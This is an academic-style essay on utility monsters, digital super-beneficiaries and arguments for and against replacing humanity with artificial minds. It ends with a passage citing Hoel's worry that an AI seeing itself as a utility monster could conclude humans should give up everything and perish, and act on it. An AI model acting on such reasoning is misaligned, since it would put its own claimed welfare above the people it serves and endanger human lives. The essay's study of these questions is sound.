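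Savulescu objects that a species is defined by genes or the ability to interbreed, neither of which matters morally. If we discovered that half of our neighbours were made of silicon, we would hardly mind. Grau replies that Williams means humanity in the everyday sense, and that we would still count the silicon neighbours as human. This reading makes the loyalty easier to defend but less useful against the monster. If silicon neighbours can belong because they share our way of life, a friendly monster that had lived among us for years might belong too.

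Williams also attacks the impartial observer that many utilitarians use. He argues that an observer who took on all the suffering in the world would find it unbearable and would want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu reply that the observer would take on the happiness as well. Grau doubts that the happiness would be much comfort, and compares the case with Dostoevsky's question of whether anyone would agree to build a happy world on the torture of one child. The criticism applies less to Harsanyi's observer, because she has a chance of living each life and never has to live them all at once.

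The limits of this loyalty are less clear. A set of teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, asks which group loyalties are acceptable, given that loyalty to one's race is not. *Bernard Williams A Reminiscence* adds that loyalty cannot plausibly justify the range of harms to animals that Williams presumably wished to defend. Loyalty to a family allows parents to feed their own children first, but not to rob the neighbours. By the same standard, loyalty to humans is a better reason for keeping our own food from the monster than for eating pigs. This leaves open whether it would also support legal privileges for humans.

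Loyalty also depends on who is choosing. In one of their 2022 studies, Caviola and colleagues asked 214 people whom a rescuer should save if a human and an equally intelligent Atlan both needed help. When the rescuer was human, 56% said the human and almost everyone else preferred a coin flip. When the rescuer was an Atlan, 40% said the Atlan, 46% preferred a coin flip and 14% said the human. Many people evidently think aliens are allowed to be loyal to their own species. If that is correct, a monster's relatives would be right to take its side, and a visitor from a third species would have no reason to take ours. Williams's argument therefore gives humans a reason to resist the monster, but no reason to deny that the outcome would be better if it ate.

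### Making the monster human

Species bias cannot affect a choice among humans, so the simplest test is to make the monster human. Suppose Maria, a human born with a rare constitution, takes the monster's place in the worked example, with a hundred neighbours and all the numbers unchanged. If a reader objects as strongly as before, bias towards humans explains none of the objection. If the reader objects less, the difference is a rough measure of the bias.

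The measure is rough because making the monster human changes other things too. Readers will find it even harder to believe that a human could enjoy food that much, so they are more likely to picture somebody else. They may also distrust Maria for the same reason they distrust the Brahmin in Robbins's story. Both effects would strengthen the objection and could hide a real species bias. It helps to use the version with only Maria and one neighbour, and to stipulate that an honest and infallible doctor has measured her welfare.

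People resist killing humans to benefit other humans. In another of the 2020 studies, Caviola and colleagues asked 142 Americans whether it is right to kill ten individuals to save a hundred. When all were humans, 51% said yes, and 46% said that killing humans would be wrong however many other humans it saved. When all were pigs, 80% said yes. The wording was brief, and some participants may have wondered whether the ten would have died anyway. But the benefit was ten times the loss, compared with only twice in Maria's case, and the beneficiaries were ordinary people whose lives were at stake. Someone who refuses even that trade has a reason for refusing Maria that is unrelated to species. The difference between humans and pigs suggests that species affects how strongly people object to killing, but is not the only source of the objection.

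The human version leaves our bias towards our own side in place, since a reader with an ordinary appetite will see herself as one of the neighbours. We can remove both biases by moving the case to a distant planet, where a hundred Atlans would have to starve so that one member of another alien species could live in bliss. People seem able to be impartial about such creatures. In the 2022 study with alien rescuers, 95% of participants thought that a human who could save either an Atlan or a member of a second alien species should flip a coin. A reader who still thinks it wrong to starve the hundred Atlans is defending neither her species nor herself, although she may be favouring the existing distribution of food, a bias that Chappell raises about a case of his own. She can also reverse the roles and ask whether one ecstatic human may eat the food of a hundred Atlans. If she allows that but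 forbids the original case, she is favouring her own species or her own side.

The charge is more damaging when nobody has to give anything up. Suppose the crate washes up on Maria's beach. Many readers will let her have it, as they might give a spare concert ticket to the friend who loves music most. People generally don't mind giving priority to a more capable human. In the 2022 study with enhanced chimpanzees, 51% of participants would save the human with greater mental capacities before the one with lesser, and nearly all the others thought the two choices equally right. A reader who would give the crate to Maria but not to the monster is treating them differently because of their species. That reader can defend this by appealing to Williams's loyalty, but can no longer say that one individual's gain is too small to outweigh the interests of a hundred.

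## Checking the verdict against a monster that begins in agony

Many readers who would leave the crate to the hundred people might change their minds if the monster were in terrible pain. Chappell uses this change of mind to argue that if one being's relief may outweigh smaller gains for everybody else, there is nothing wrong in principle with one being outweighing all the others. That would remove the objection specific to Nozick's case.

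### How Chappell builds the case

Chappell needs a being whose interests really outweigh everyone else's combined. He doubts that happiness can give a being this much at stake, since further good years seem to add less and less to a life, whereas there is no plausible limit to how bad a growing total of suffering can be. So he imagines the Negative Utility Monster, a creature that lives as long as we like, suffers immensely at every moment and cannot die. It has to be unkillable because otherwise the best thing to do would be to kill it, as a reader pointed out when Chappell first published the argument on his blog in 2018.

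Chappell begins with a large pile of unowned resources. Anything in the pile that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare the monster a year of agony. Utilitarianism implies that the monster should get the whole pile. Chappell finds this "very plausibly correct", and it is hard to disagree.

Suppose we change the worked example in the same way, so that the monster begins at −10,000 instead of 0 and still gains 10 units of welfare from each unit of food. All 1,000 units would then bring it to 0. If the hundred people keep their food, the total is 5,000 − 10,000 = −5,000. If the monster gets everything, the people die and the total is 0. The monster again gains 10,000 and the people again lose 5,000, so for a utilitarian nothing important has changed. A reader who thinks the monster now has a much better claim must be responding to its starting welfare.

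### Food and lives that people already have

Chappell then supposes that the resources belong to other people, who may die without them, though the monster's relief still far exceeds their loss. He also stipulates that there will be no future generations whatever happens. Humanity can enjoy a last few years or end itself early for the monster's sake. He grants that the utilitarian verdict is "much less obviously correct" here than before, but he still thinks it defensible.

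The stipulation about future generations is meant to remove the value that living people have for their descendants. It also makes the sacrifice smaller, because each victim has only a few years left to lose, whereas Nozick's victims might lose most of a lifetime.

Chappell suggests that critics who side with the people may be showing status quo bias, an unjustified preference for the way things already are. Why should the monster suffer just because we happen to start out with the resources it needs? He writes that losing his own life would be very bad for him, but not nearly as bad as centuries of agony would be for the monster.

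We can test for this bias by swapping the starting positions. Suppose the negative monster already has the 1,000 units of food, which keep it at 0, and a hundred people will starve unless they get them. Feeding the people would send the monster back to −10,000. A reader who would leave the food where it is in both versions is deciding by who had it first. That could reflect a bias, or the principle that taking something from someone is harder to justify than not giving it to them. The principle has some force if the people grew the food, and very little if the food just happened to be nearest to them. It has the most force when it protects the people's lives, because chance did not give those lives to them instead of to the monster.

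Swapping the positions gives a different result with Nozick's happy monster. Suppose the monster has all the food and a welfare level of 10,000, while a hundred people are about to starve. Most readers would probably take the food from the monster, even though this changes the status quo. Attachment to the status quo therefore cannot be their main reason for siding with the people in the original case.

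### Giving everyone a little

A referee put a harder case to Chappell. The monster is at −220 and nine others are at −200. Each of ten resources can relieve two points of suffering for the monster or one point for anyone else.

| | Monster | Each of the nine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −220 | −200 | −2,020 |
| One resource each | −218 | −199 | −2,009 |
| All ten to the monster | −200 | −200 | −2,000 |

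Some people may prefer to give one resource to each individual. Chappell replies that identical treatment is fair when everyone has identical interests, but unfair when some have greater needs and would benefit more than those who are already better off. He admits he could be wrong, but expects his critics' judgement to be tentative at best.

People who prefer the equal split cannot appeal to priority for the worse off or equality of welfare, because giving everything to the monster helps the worst-off individual most and leaves all ten at the same level. They have to say that spreading benefits widely matters in itself. This is closer to a pure objection to one being outweighing everyone else than Nozick's own case provides, and it is not very persuasive.

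But a small change makes it more persuasive. If all ten individuals start at −200 and everything else stays the same, giving all ten resources to the monster leaves it at −180 and the others at −200, for a total of −1,980. The equal split produces −1,989, so the utilitarian advantage is still nine points. The monster no longer has a greater need than the others, though, and it ends up better off than everyone else. A reader who is now less confident in the verdict was relying on the monster's need, so her earlier confidence doesn't carry over to a monster that begins at 0 and wants bliss.

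### Why Nozick's monster seems worse

Chappell offers two explanations of why Nozick's case looks so much worse than his own. The first is that readers misimagine Nozick's monster as a creature whose welfare can't rise very high. The negative monster avoids this problem because suffering can accumulate without limit.

This explanation works best if welfare has a ceiling but no floor. Pummer agrees there is no floor, because a stay in hell can always last another day and would be worse if it did, but he is not sure there is a ceiling. He adds that if welfare had to have either both limits or neither, the lack of a floor would mean there is no ceiling either. A happy monster would then be possible, and Chappell could say only that we fail to imagine it.

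Chappell's second explanation is for readers who insist they can imagine Nozick's monster and still object. He suggests that they may be responding to how well off the monster already is. In the new version of the worked example, all the welfare the monster gains lies below 0, and all the welfare the people lose lies above it. A prioritarian therefore favours the monster even more strongly than a utilitarian does. When the monster starts at 0, she gives less weight to all but its first 50 units, because the rest lie above anything the people lose.

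The negative monster is both easier to imagine and worse off, so we can't determine which explanation is correct by comparing the two monsters. We can distinguish the two explanations with the small trade in which ten people at 50 each lose 1 unit and an eleventh gains 20. A reader can easily imagine the eleventh person starting at −50 or at 100. If she approves of the trade in the first case but objects in the second, priority for the worse off is a better explanation of her answers.

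She may instead believe that relieving suffering matters more than adding happiness, whoever receives it. *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* describes an extreme form of this belief, on which no amount of happiness can outweigh any amount of suffering. Extreme forms have strange results of their own. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson* quotes a choice between a century of bliss for everyone, followed by a pinprick, and a century of torture for one person with neither pleasure nor pain for anyone else. If there are enough people, the pinpricks add up to more suffering than the torture, and a view that counts only suffering prefers the torture. (The Center replies that classical utilitarianism faces worse cases.)

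A milder view might count each unit of suffering double. That would strengthen the negative monster's claim, but it would not help the hundred people against Nozick's monster. Only happiness is at stake there, so the totals would still be 5,000 and 10,000. A special concern for suffering can therefore explain why the negative monster's claim seems strong, but not why the claim of Nozick's monster seems weak. A reader can test which concern she has by imagining that the monster gains 10,000 from higher and higher starting points. She cares especially about suffering if its claim stops getting weaker once it starts at 0 or above, and gives priority to the worse off if its claim keeps getting weaker.

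### Whether the happy monster gains anything

Chappell's argument succeeds against anyone who says that one individual's interests could never outweigh everyone else's. For example, every driver should pull over for an ambulance carrying one patient. But that doesn't mean they should pull over for a racing driver who would enjoy the empty road enormously, and Nozick's monster is more like the racing driver.

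Chappell sees this gap. He thinks that if the objection rests on priority for the worse off, it is only as strong as prioritarian intuitions in general, and utilitarians already have responses to those. Some consider prioritarianism a minor variation on their own view and don't bother to dispute it. Others, he says, citing Greene and Baron, treat the intuitions as useful rules of thumb because resources usually do more good for people who have less.

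Neither response gives much support to the happy monster's claims. Prioritarianism differs little from utilitarianism when everyone is at a similar level, but the two views disagree about the monster. The second response needs evidence that people are misapplying a rule about resources, and Greene and Baron's experiments did not settle whether they are. An objection is also no weaker for being old, so someone who had good reasons to be a prioritarian before she heard of the monster has the same reasons not to feed it now.

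### The priority monster

Prioritarianism does not easily avoid the monster's claims, however. If we weigh welfare by its square root, the monster needs more welfare to outweigh the hundred people, but it still does so above 500,000. To protect them however happy the monster becomes, a prioritarian has to limit how much one being's welfare can matter. Stroppa defends such a view, asymptotic prioritarianism, on which extra welfare always counts for something but its total importance within one life approaches a limit. For any small benefit to an ordinary person, there is then some level of welfare so high that no benefit to anyone at that level, however large, could matter more. Stroppa considers this a drawback but thinks it worth accepting. We hardly need to know how much happier a meal would make a very rich person before we give it to a hungry child.

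The more serious trouble arises at very low levels of welfare. Suppose a unit of welfare has a weight of 1 at level 0, and the weight doubles with every 1,000 units further down and halves with every 1,000 units further up. This makes very little difference among ordinary people, since a unit counts for only about 3.5% more at level 0 than at level 50. It still favors the hundred over Nozick's monster, because their loss counts for about 4,914 and the monster's whole gain for only about 1,441. But at −13,000, one unit has a weight of more than 8,000, which exceeds the hundred's entire loss. If one unit is the difference that a mild headache makes, this view implies that we should let all hundred people starve to spare a monster at that level a mild headache.

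A being this badly off is one of Pummer's priority monsters, and Chappell mentions in a footnote that his own monster might be another. Chappell's monster gains far more than other people lose, so utilitarians and prioritarians agree about it, and they disagree only when the monster's gain is tiny.

Choosing gentler weights may not solve it. Pummer's argument moves by small steps:

1. Begin with a very large benefit for the worst-off person alive.
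2. A slightly smaller benefit for someone much worse off would be better.
3. A slightly smaller benefit again, for someone much worse off again, would be better still.
4. After enough steps, a tiny benefit for an unimaginably badly off being is better than the very large benefit at the start.

To make the steps concrete, Pummer imagines Alfred and Abby, who are both in equally intense pain every day, though Abby's life is much longer. We can spare Alfred 365 days of pain, or spare Abby six minutes less pain than that. Helping Abby seems better, and Pummer thinks this is at least as plausible as the judgements that make people prioritarians. If so, it is arbitrary to accept those judgements and reject one of the steps.

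He also considers how a prioritarian might avoid this conclusion. She could ignore trivial benefits, such as relief from a headache. But a week's relief from intense pain is not trivial, and the same steps would put it ahead of an enormous benefit to a being that is itself terribly badly off, provided the person in pain is much worse off still. Or she could judge how badly off someone is by the average quality of their life instead of its total. Someone who has spent one year in hell would then have priority over someone who has spent 10,000 years in a very slightly milder one, which is hard to believe.

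Nebel and Stefánsson, in *Calibration Dilemmas in the Ethics of Distribution*, reach a similar result without monsters. Let a unit of welfare be a year of very happy life. Suppose that, whatever level of welfare two people share, a prioritarian would rather keep them both there than lower one by 0.9 units and raise the other by 1. This moderate-sounding preference commits her to refusing any change that lowers half the population by 8 units each, no matter how many units the other half would gain. Nebel and Stefánsson think this gives utilitarianism some support, though they find that related results are a problem for the usual utilitarian explanation of why wealth inequality is bad.

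Pummer concludes only that utilitarianism is more plausible than prioritarianism in one respect. He also constructs a parallel series of steps that leads to the utility monster. At each step everyone else's benefits shrink slightly while the monster's grow enormously, until the monster has everything and the others have nothing. He finds that result implausible too. A utilitarian who uses the first series against prioritarians has to accept the result of the second. Rejecting a step in the second series, even one that looks plausible, makes it easier for prioritarians to reject a step in the first.

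## Deciding whether to create super-beneficiaries

Nozick's thought experiment starts with a utility monster that already exists, so he doesn't ask whether anyone should create one. Designers of artificial minds might one day face that question. Shulman and Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that computers could run minds that get far more welfare out of resources than humans do. They call such a mind a super-beneficiary because they consider "utility monster" a rude name for a being with unusually great needs or an extraordinarily good life. A super-beneficiary need not have a higher moral status than humans. Each unit of its welfare counts the same as a unit of anyone else's, but it gains more units from the same resources.

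### Nine routes to superhuman welfare

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways a digital mind could become a super-beneficiary. Some apply only under particular theories of welfare.

| Route | How it could yield more welfare from the same resources | Theory of welfare it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | Anyone with the hardware can copy a digital mind quickly | Any |
| Cost of living | A digital mind needs no food, housing or medicine | Any |
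| Subjective speed | Faster hardware fits more experience into a calendar year | Any on which a longer life keeps adding welfare |
| Hedonic skew | The mind spends more of its time in pleasure and less in pain | Any that counts pleasure |
| Hedonic range | The mind feels pleasures too intense for a human brain | Any that counts pleasure |
| Inexpensive preferences | The mind wants things that are easy to provide | Desire theories |
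| Preference strength | The mind wants things more strongly than humans can | Desire theories |
| Objective goods and flourishing | The mind reaches superhuman levels of knowledge, friendship or achievement | Objective list theories and theories of flourishing |
| Mind scale | Designers choose the size of mind that yields most welfare for its cost | Any, though the best size may vary with the theory |

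To illustrate how little energy digital minds might need, Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 months of life instead of one. If a month is worth as much to a digital mind as to a human, the digital minds get 120 times as much welfare from the energy, whereas the monster in the worked example gets only twice as much from its food as the people do. Yet each of the ten may have a life no better than ours. Together they resemble one of Karnofsky's utility legions more than Nozick's monster, and we can easily imagine their lives.

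Speed comes closer to Nozick's case, because it would allow one individual to keep benefiting from more resources. Computer chips run at millions of times the firing rate of human neurons, so Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than we do. Such a mind could live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Each of those years would cost about as much as it would at a slower speed, because running a mind twice as fast takes about twice the hardware. But a digital mind that became a thousand times richer could buy enough hardware to live roughly a thousand times longer in subjective time, which a human can't do. Chappell would doubt that it gains a thousand times the welfare, since he thinks further years add little once a life's core projects are complete.

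The argument that more intense pleasures are possible comes from evolution. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, but no single meal or mating affects its reproductive success nearly as much. Natural selection may therefore have produced pains more intense than any pleasure, and engineers could perhaps build minds whose pleasures are as intense as the worst pains. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that this is speculative.

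Preferences that take few resources to satisfy are easier to engineer but less convincing as a source of welfare. A designer could build a mind whose only desire is that at least fourteen stars exist. On the simplest desire theory, its life would go perfectly and require almost no resources. Most people would probably take this as a reason to doubt the theory rather than to build billions of such minds. Stronger preferences raise the problem that Harsanyi's theorem left open, because we can infer from a mind's choices how strong its desires are relative to each other, but not relative to a human's.

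Shulman and Bostrom argue that having so many routes makes it more likely that at least one will work. This is reasonable, but the routes are not independent, because they all fail if digital minds can't have welfare.

### Whether AI systems have welfare

Nobody knows whether any existing AI system has welfare. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 perspectives on consciousness with expert judgements about 206 possible indicators. It found that the evidence was against the language models of 2024 being conscious, but not decisively, and much less strongly than for ELIZA, a simple early chatbot. The same method strongly favoured consciousness in chickens. The researchers urge particular caution about the exact probabilities, and their result doesn't cover models built since.

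Consciousness may not be enough for welfare either. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) discusses sentientism, the view that a being matters morally only if some of its experiences feel good or bad. On this view, a machine that saw colours but never liked or disliked anything would have no claim to the crate on the beach.

The most detailed forecasts come from Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*. In February and March 2025 they surveyed 67 people, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. By a digital mind they meant any computer that has experiences of its own. Participants put the chance that digital minds are possible in principle at 90% (the median answer). For the chance that someone will have created one, the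 median answers were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already took digital minds seriously.

Other surveys also find more belief in future AI consciousness than in present AI consciousness. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public, whose median estimates of the chance that AI with subjective experience will exist by 2034 were 25–30%. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) describes a survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, in which 6% of respondents said that some current AI systems are conscious and 39% said that some future ones will be. The survey did not let respondents answer "unsure".

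Caviola and Saad also asked about super-beneficiaries, which they defined as digital minds with more than 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare. Participants estimated what share of all digital welfare these minds would have ten years after the first digital mind. The median was 7.5%, and the most common answer was 0%. Some participants doubted that "1,000 times" a human's welfare means anything. These answers are weak evidence about super-beneficiaries in Shulman and Bostrom's sense, because a mind with an ordinary capacity for welfare can still be superhumanly efficient if it needs few resources. Assuming that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, the median forecast was that digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years.

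The welfare of digital minds might not be positive. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), the median forecast was 5, but a fifth of those who answered expected it to be negative. Some feared that training would involve suffering, or that owners would treat digital minds as tools. Anyone who creates super-beneficiaries therefore risks producing a being in agony, like Chappell's monster, instead of a happy one like Nozick's.

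### What acceptance implies before any monster exists

Suppose the risk of suffering is negligible and someone could create the monster from the worked example. On the total view, a monster with a welfare of 0 adds nothing to the sum, and neither does one that doesn't exist yet. Creating the monster and giving it all 1,000 units of food would therefore raise the total from 5,000 to 10,000, just as feeding an existing one would. If failing to feed an existing monster is a loss of 5,000, so is failing to create one. Shulman and Bostrom note that many views on which new good lives are valuable imply that failing to populate the future with super-beneficiaries would be an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss of the future's value.

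Other reasons for accepting the monster's claims don't so easily support creating one. Someone may think that a hungry monster should get the crate of food because it already exists and would benefit most. If there is no monster, nobody is deprived when the people eat the food themselves. So we can accept a rule for dividing things among claimants without accepting that we should create more claimants.

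### Shiller's argument for replacing humanity

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) goes further than recommending that we create such beings. Shiller argues that we should let them take our place:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and unfulfillable desires.
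3. If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make later generations much better off, we should make it, even if this changes who will exist. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
4. Resources are finite, and they would do more good sustaining artificial creatures than sustaining humans.
5. Humanity could die out without much cost to the people alive at the time.
6. So once we can design creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours, we should engineer our own extinction and devote the resources to them.

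Shiller rules out force and suicide. Each generation of humans could be smaller than the one before, and the final one would have its artificial offspring for company. He leaves open whether we would do wrong by refusing, and says only that replacement would be the good and decent thing to do. His proposal doesn't require the fourth degree of acceptance, since nobody gives up their life. The artificial offspring would use resources that would otherwise have gone to humans who don't exist yet, which makes the case more like the crate than like Nozick's.

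The third premise is the main moral one. Shiller supports it with a more familiar principle, that we should not benefit ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain. Most people think it wrong to heat the planet for profit, even if the people who suffer would never have been born under a different policy. In such cases we choose a worse-off group of people over a better-off one, without making any particular person worse off. Shiller infers that if we should avoid choosing the worse-off group, we should also be willing to choose an even better-off one. He adds that almost every large policy does some harm in the far future, so we could hardly act unless we gave future benefits some weight.

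This second point shows that benefits to future generations have some weight, but not as much as harms. Someone could think we must not leave our descendants a ruined planet but need not give up much to make their lives superb. The fifth premise is therefore very important. For many people, having no children or grandchildren would be a great loss, and artificial offspring might not make up for it. Shiller partly allows for this by suggesting that a right to reproductive autonomy may let people have natural children anyway.

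Rejecting the total view does not defeat his argument. He says our reasons may come from a concern that whoever exists should be as well off as possible, rather than a concern that there should be as much welfare as possible. A couple who want one child could accept that version.

He answers three objections. The first is that imperfections make life richer. He replies that designers can include the useful ones, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans had exactly the right amount of misery. The second is that medicine could perfect humans instead. He replies that it would have to work on bodies that nobody designed for easy repair, and that we would still need a lot of food and space. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial creatures could differ from each other even more, but he concedes that we could keep a token number of humans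 for diversity's sake. Keeping them would take few resources, and it means his argument does not really require extinction.

Another objection is that what is valuable about humanity might be irreplaceable. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, mentions philosophers who think we have reason to preserve valuable things even when we could replace them with something better. People often treat old buildings and languages this way. Shiller challenges critics to identify what could not be replaced, and thinks naturalness is an arbitrary answer. But if the value lies in this particular species and its history, a better species would not preserve it, even if it had the same valuable features.

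### Recent defences of replacement

Some people now publicly advocate replacing humanity with AI. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls them "AI successionists" and describes an invitation-only symposium about building a "Worthy Successor". One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, told the meeting that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton as saying that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that we should not resist it. Inevitability wouldn't make succession good, and successors that displaced us might have no welfare at all.

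Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues for making artificial successors on different grounds: our own lives could be more meaningful if human-like lives continued after we die. This is a reason to create artificial minds alongside humans, but not to phase humans out. *Eigenism* (2026) responds more directly to the idea of replacement. It focuses on how new lives would relate to the pattern of life that already exists, and favours growth that integrates new minds into that pattern. Shiller could answer that artificial offspring raised by humans would be part of the pattern.

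Each side also offers a psychological explanation to undermine the other's view. Shiller suggests that people are reluctant to accept his conclusion because they are attached to their own species, an attachment he compares to biases about sex and race. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that successionist ideas spread because the risks of AI are painful to think about and seeing humanity's replacement as heroic or inevitable is comforting. Either explanation may be true of many people, but neither shows whether Shiller's premises are true.

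### Agar's reason not to create them

The philosopher Nicholas Agar opposed creating "posthumans" in 2010. As Shulman and Bostrom present this line of argument, we have a moral reason not to create such beings because, once they existed, they would have a dominant claim to scarce resources and we might have to transfer everything to them.

Agar's reason for not creating super-beneficiaries is strongest if the monster's claims are valid. Suppose a couple could feed a child only by going hungry themselves. If they had the child, they would owe it food, which is a good reason not to have one. They wrong nobody by remaining childless. Similarly, someone can accept that an existing monster should get our food while denying that we have any duty to create one.

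In the worked example, this depends on the degree of acceptance. Suppose we create the monster and give it only the crate of 10 units. It reaches a welfare of 100, each of the hundred people stays at 50, and the total rises to 5,100. Nobody is worse off, so this looks like benign addition. But if we accept all the monster's claims, it then also has a claim to the other 1,000 units, and the people have to die. If we accept only its claim to unowned resources, the people are safe and Agar's reason is much weaker.

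A utilitarian would still create the monster. She agrees that the people's deaths count against doing so, but total welfare would end up at 10,100, and she counts the monster's gain whether or not it would have existed anyway. To refuse, we have to think that a being's claims depend on its existence, so the welfare it would have had gives us no comparable reason to create it. Many people hold this view about having children, and it is at least as plausible here.

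Agar's reason is also relative to humans. Impartial aliens could agree that humans have a reason not to create the monster and still think that the world would be better with it. The reason disappears if there is plenty for everyone, and it gives no guidance about what to do once somebody else has created a monster.

### Duties only to people who exist anyway

A more general reason not to create super-beneficiaries comes from the philosopher Jan Narveson, who held that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". Such views are called person-affecting. On a strict version, we have no moral reason to create a happy monster, and a duty not to create one that would harm people who already exist.

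The trouble is that strict versions ignore future people too. Hong gives an example in which we can conserve the environment or exploit it:

| Choice | Present people | Future people |
|---|---|---|
| Conserve | 100 | 100 (one group) |
| Exploit | 110 | 50 (a different group) |

Most of us think we should conserve. But exploiting makes nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been, because the future people with a welfare of 50 would not exist if we conserved. A strict person-affecting view therefore can't imply that exploiting is worse. A weaker version can if it treats effects on particular people as only one consideration among several. But total welfare can then be another, and it may favour replacing humanity.

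Strict views also protect humans less than they seem to. If humanity died out gradually, as Shiller proposes, the people alive at each stage might lose very little. Hong points out that such views cannot count a world where a super-beneficiary has replaced one human as equally good as the original. If the two were equally good, making the super-beneficiary happier would make its world better than the original. But nobody would be better off than in the original, since the super-beneficiary doesn't exist there. The two worlds must therefore be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. On these views, then, there is neither a duty to replace humans nor an objection to replacing them.

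Once somebody has created a single slow digital mind, speeding up its subjective experience benefits an individual who already exists, so even a strict person-affecting view counts the gain.

Many people accept an asymmetry in which we have a duty not to create miserable lives but no duty to create happy ones. Shulman and Bostrom note that this gives us strong reason to avoid creating digital minds that suffer enormously, even if that requires large sacrifices from humans. They also mention versions of the asymmetry on which we must keep the future's total welfare above zero. If the future will contain a lot of suffering, such a view could require us to create happy super-beneficiaries to offset it.

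### Hong's group prioritarianism

Hong wants a theory that counts only welfare and still implies that replacing humanity would be worse than sharing with super-beneficiaries. He assumes that Nozick was right about the monster, so the theory is not independent evidence against the monster's claims. But someone who cares only about welfare could use it to defend humanity.

He argues against a principle he calls Beneficent Replacement. Suppose the resources that sustain one happy human could sustain ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times her welfare. According to the principle, replacing her with the ten makes the world better. If we apply it to one human after another, every step is an improvement, and the best world contains no humans. The total view implies the principle, as do the average view and ordinary prioritarianism. For example, if we weigh welfare by its square root, a human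 at 50 counts for about 7, while ten super-beneficiaries at 5,000 each together count for about 707.

Hong's solution is to apply priority to groups instead of individuals. He writes the value of a population X as

O(X) = g(wₛ(xₛ)) + g(wₕ(xₕ)).

Here xₛ and xₕ are the percentages of resources that go to super-beneficiaries and to humans, and wₛ and wₕ give the total welfare that each group gets from its share. The function g always rises with a group's welfare, but more and more slowly, so extra welfare adds less value in a group that already has a lot. If g flattens enough, at some point ten more super-beneficiaries add less value than one more human, and Beneficent Replacement is false.

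If g is the square root and super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, the best division gives humans about 0.1% of resources. If g is the natural logarithm, the best division is equal. The theory does not determine which function is right. With the square root, extinction is only slightly worse than the best division, since giving humans nothing lowers the score from about 316.4 to 316.2, or by 0.05%. With the logarithm, the score falls without limit as humanity's share approaches zero.

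The theory also protects humanity much better than it protects individual humans, so it will do little to reassure a reader who objects to killing people for the monster. If the hundred people in the worked example are treated as one group and the monster as another, the best outcome with the square root leaves 33 people alive and gives the rest of the food to the monster. Ordinary prioritarianism with the same square root saves 99.

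The theory's verdicts also depend on what counts as a group. If each individual is a separate group, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to one group, it becomes the total view. Hong suggests defining groups by features that explain large differences in welfare, which would separate humans from super-beneficiaries. But he needs a further principle, because otherwise the theory implies that we could improve the world by creating new groups. If we take the square root of each group's total welfare, one group with a total of 1,000 scores about 32, while two groups with 500 each score about 45 together. Slightly oppressing bald people, so that they became a separate group, could then count as an improvement.

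To prevent this, Hong proposes that populations containing different groups are incomparable. Since humanity already exists, we can choose among three futures: humans alone, humans together with super-beneficiaries, or super-beneficiaries after human extinction. The first is incomparable with the other two, so we have no duty to create super-beneficiaries. The second and third contain the same two groups over history, so we can compare them, and extinction is worse. Hong wants both conclusions, but his proposal also implies that creating a new group through oppression doesn't make the world worse, which he admits is unsavoury. Someone who can't accept that can still decline to create super-beneficiaries for Agar's reason, which doesn't depend on a theory of groups.

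## What humans would owe to super-beneficiaries that already exist

Once a company or a government has created super-beneficiaries, Agar's reason no longer applies, and humans have to decide how much to share with them.

### What each degree would demand

The first degree of acceptance, that the beings' gain makes the outcome better, does not by itself oblige humans to do anything. The second gives super-beneficiaries priority for whatever nobody owns yet, such as new sources of energy, unclaimed land and the materials for more computers. This may amount to nearly all future resources, even though most useful things on Earth already have owners. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that the overwhelming majority of future resources lie in outer space, where present property arrangements settle little. A society with access to them could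 quickly dwarf one without.

The third degree would mean taxing what people already own. A utilitarian tax would first take the things that benefit their owners least, perhaps second homes, and would continue as long as the next thing taken would benefit a digital mind more than its owner. Only rejecting the fourth degree would stop the tax before it took what people need to live.

Ending human reproduction falls between the third and fourth degrees, because people would lose the children they wanted but nobody would die early. Shiller would leave people free to have children anyway. That freedom might mean little if the state taxed away all inheritances and digital minds had first claim to everything unowned, since children would start with nothing and have no way to acquire anything. Humanity could die out in this way even if everybody rejected the fourth degree.

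The fourth degree is extinction by sacrifice, in which people give up what they need to live. Shiller finds it about as plausible that we should replace all animal life on Earth as that we should replace ourselves.

### The utilitarian verdict and what could soften it

Shulman and Bostrom write that under a simple utilitarianism, assuming everyone complies, humans ought to transfer all resources to the super-beneficiaries and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful". They don't recommend this. Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, worries that an AI that saw itself as a utility monster could reach the same conclusion and act on it. He thinks this would count as a success in giving the AI moral values rather than a malfunction.

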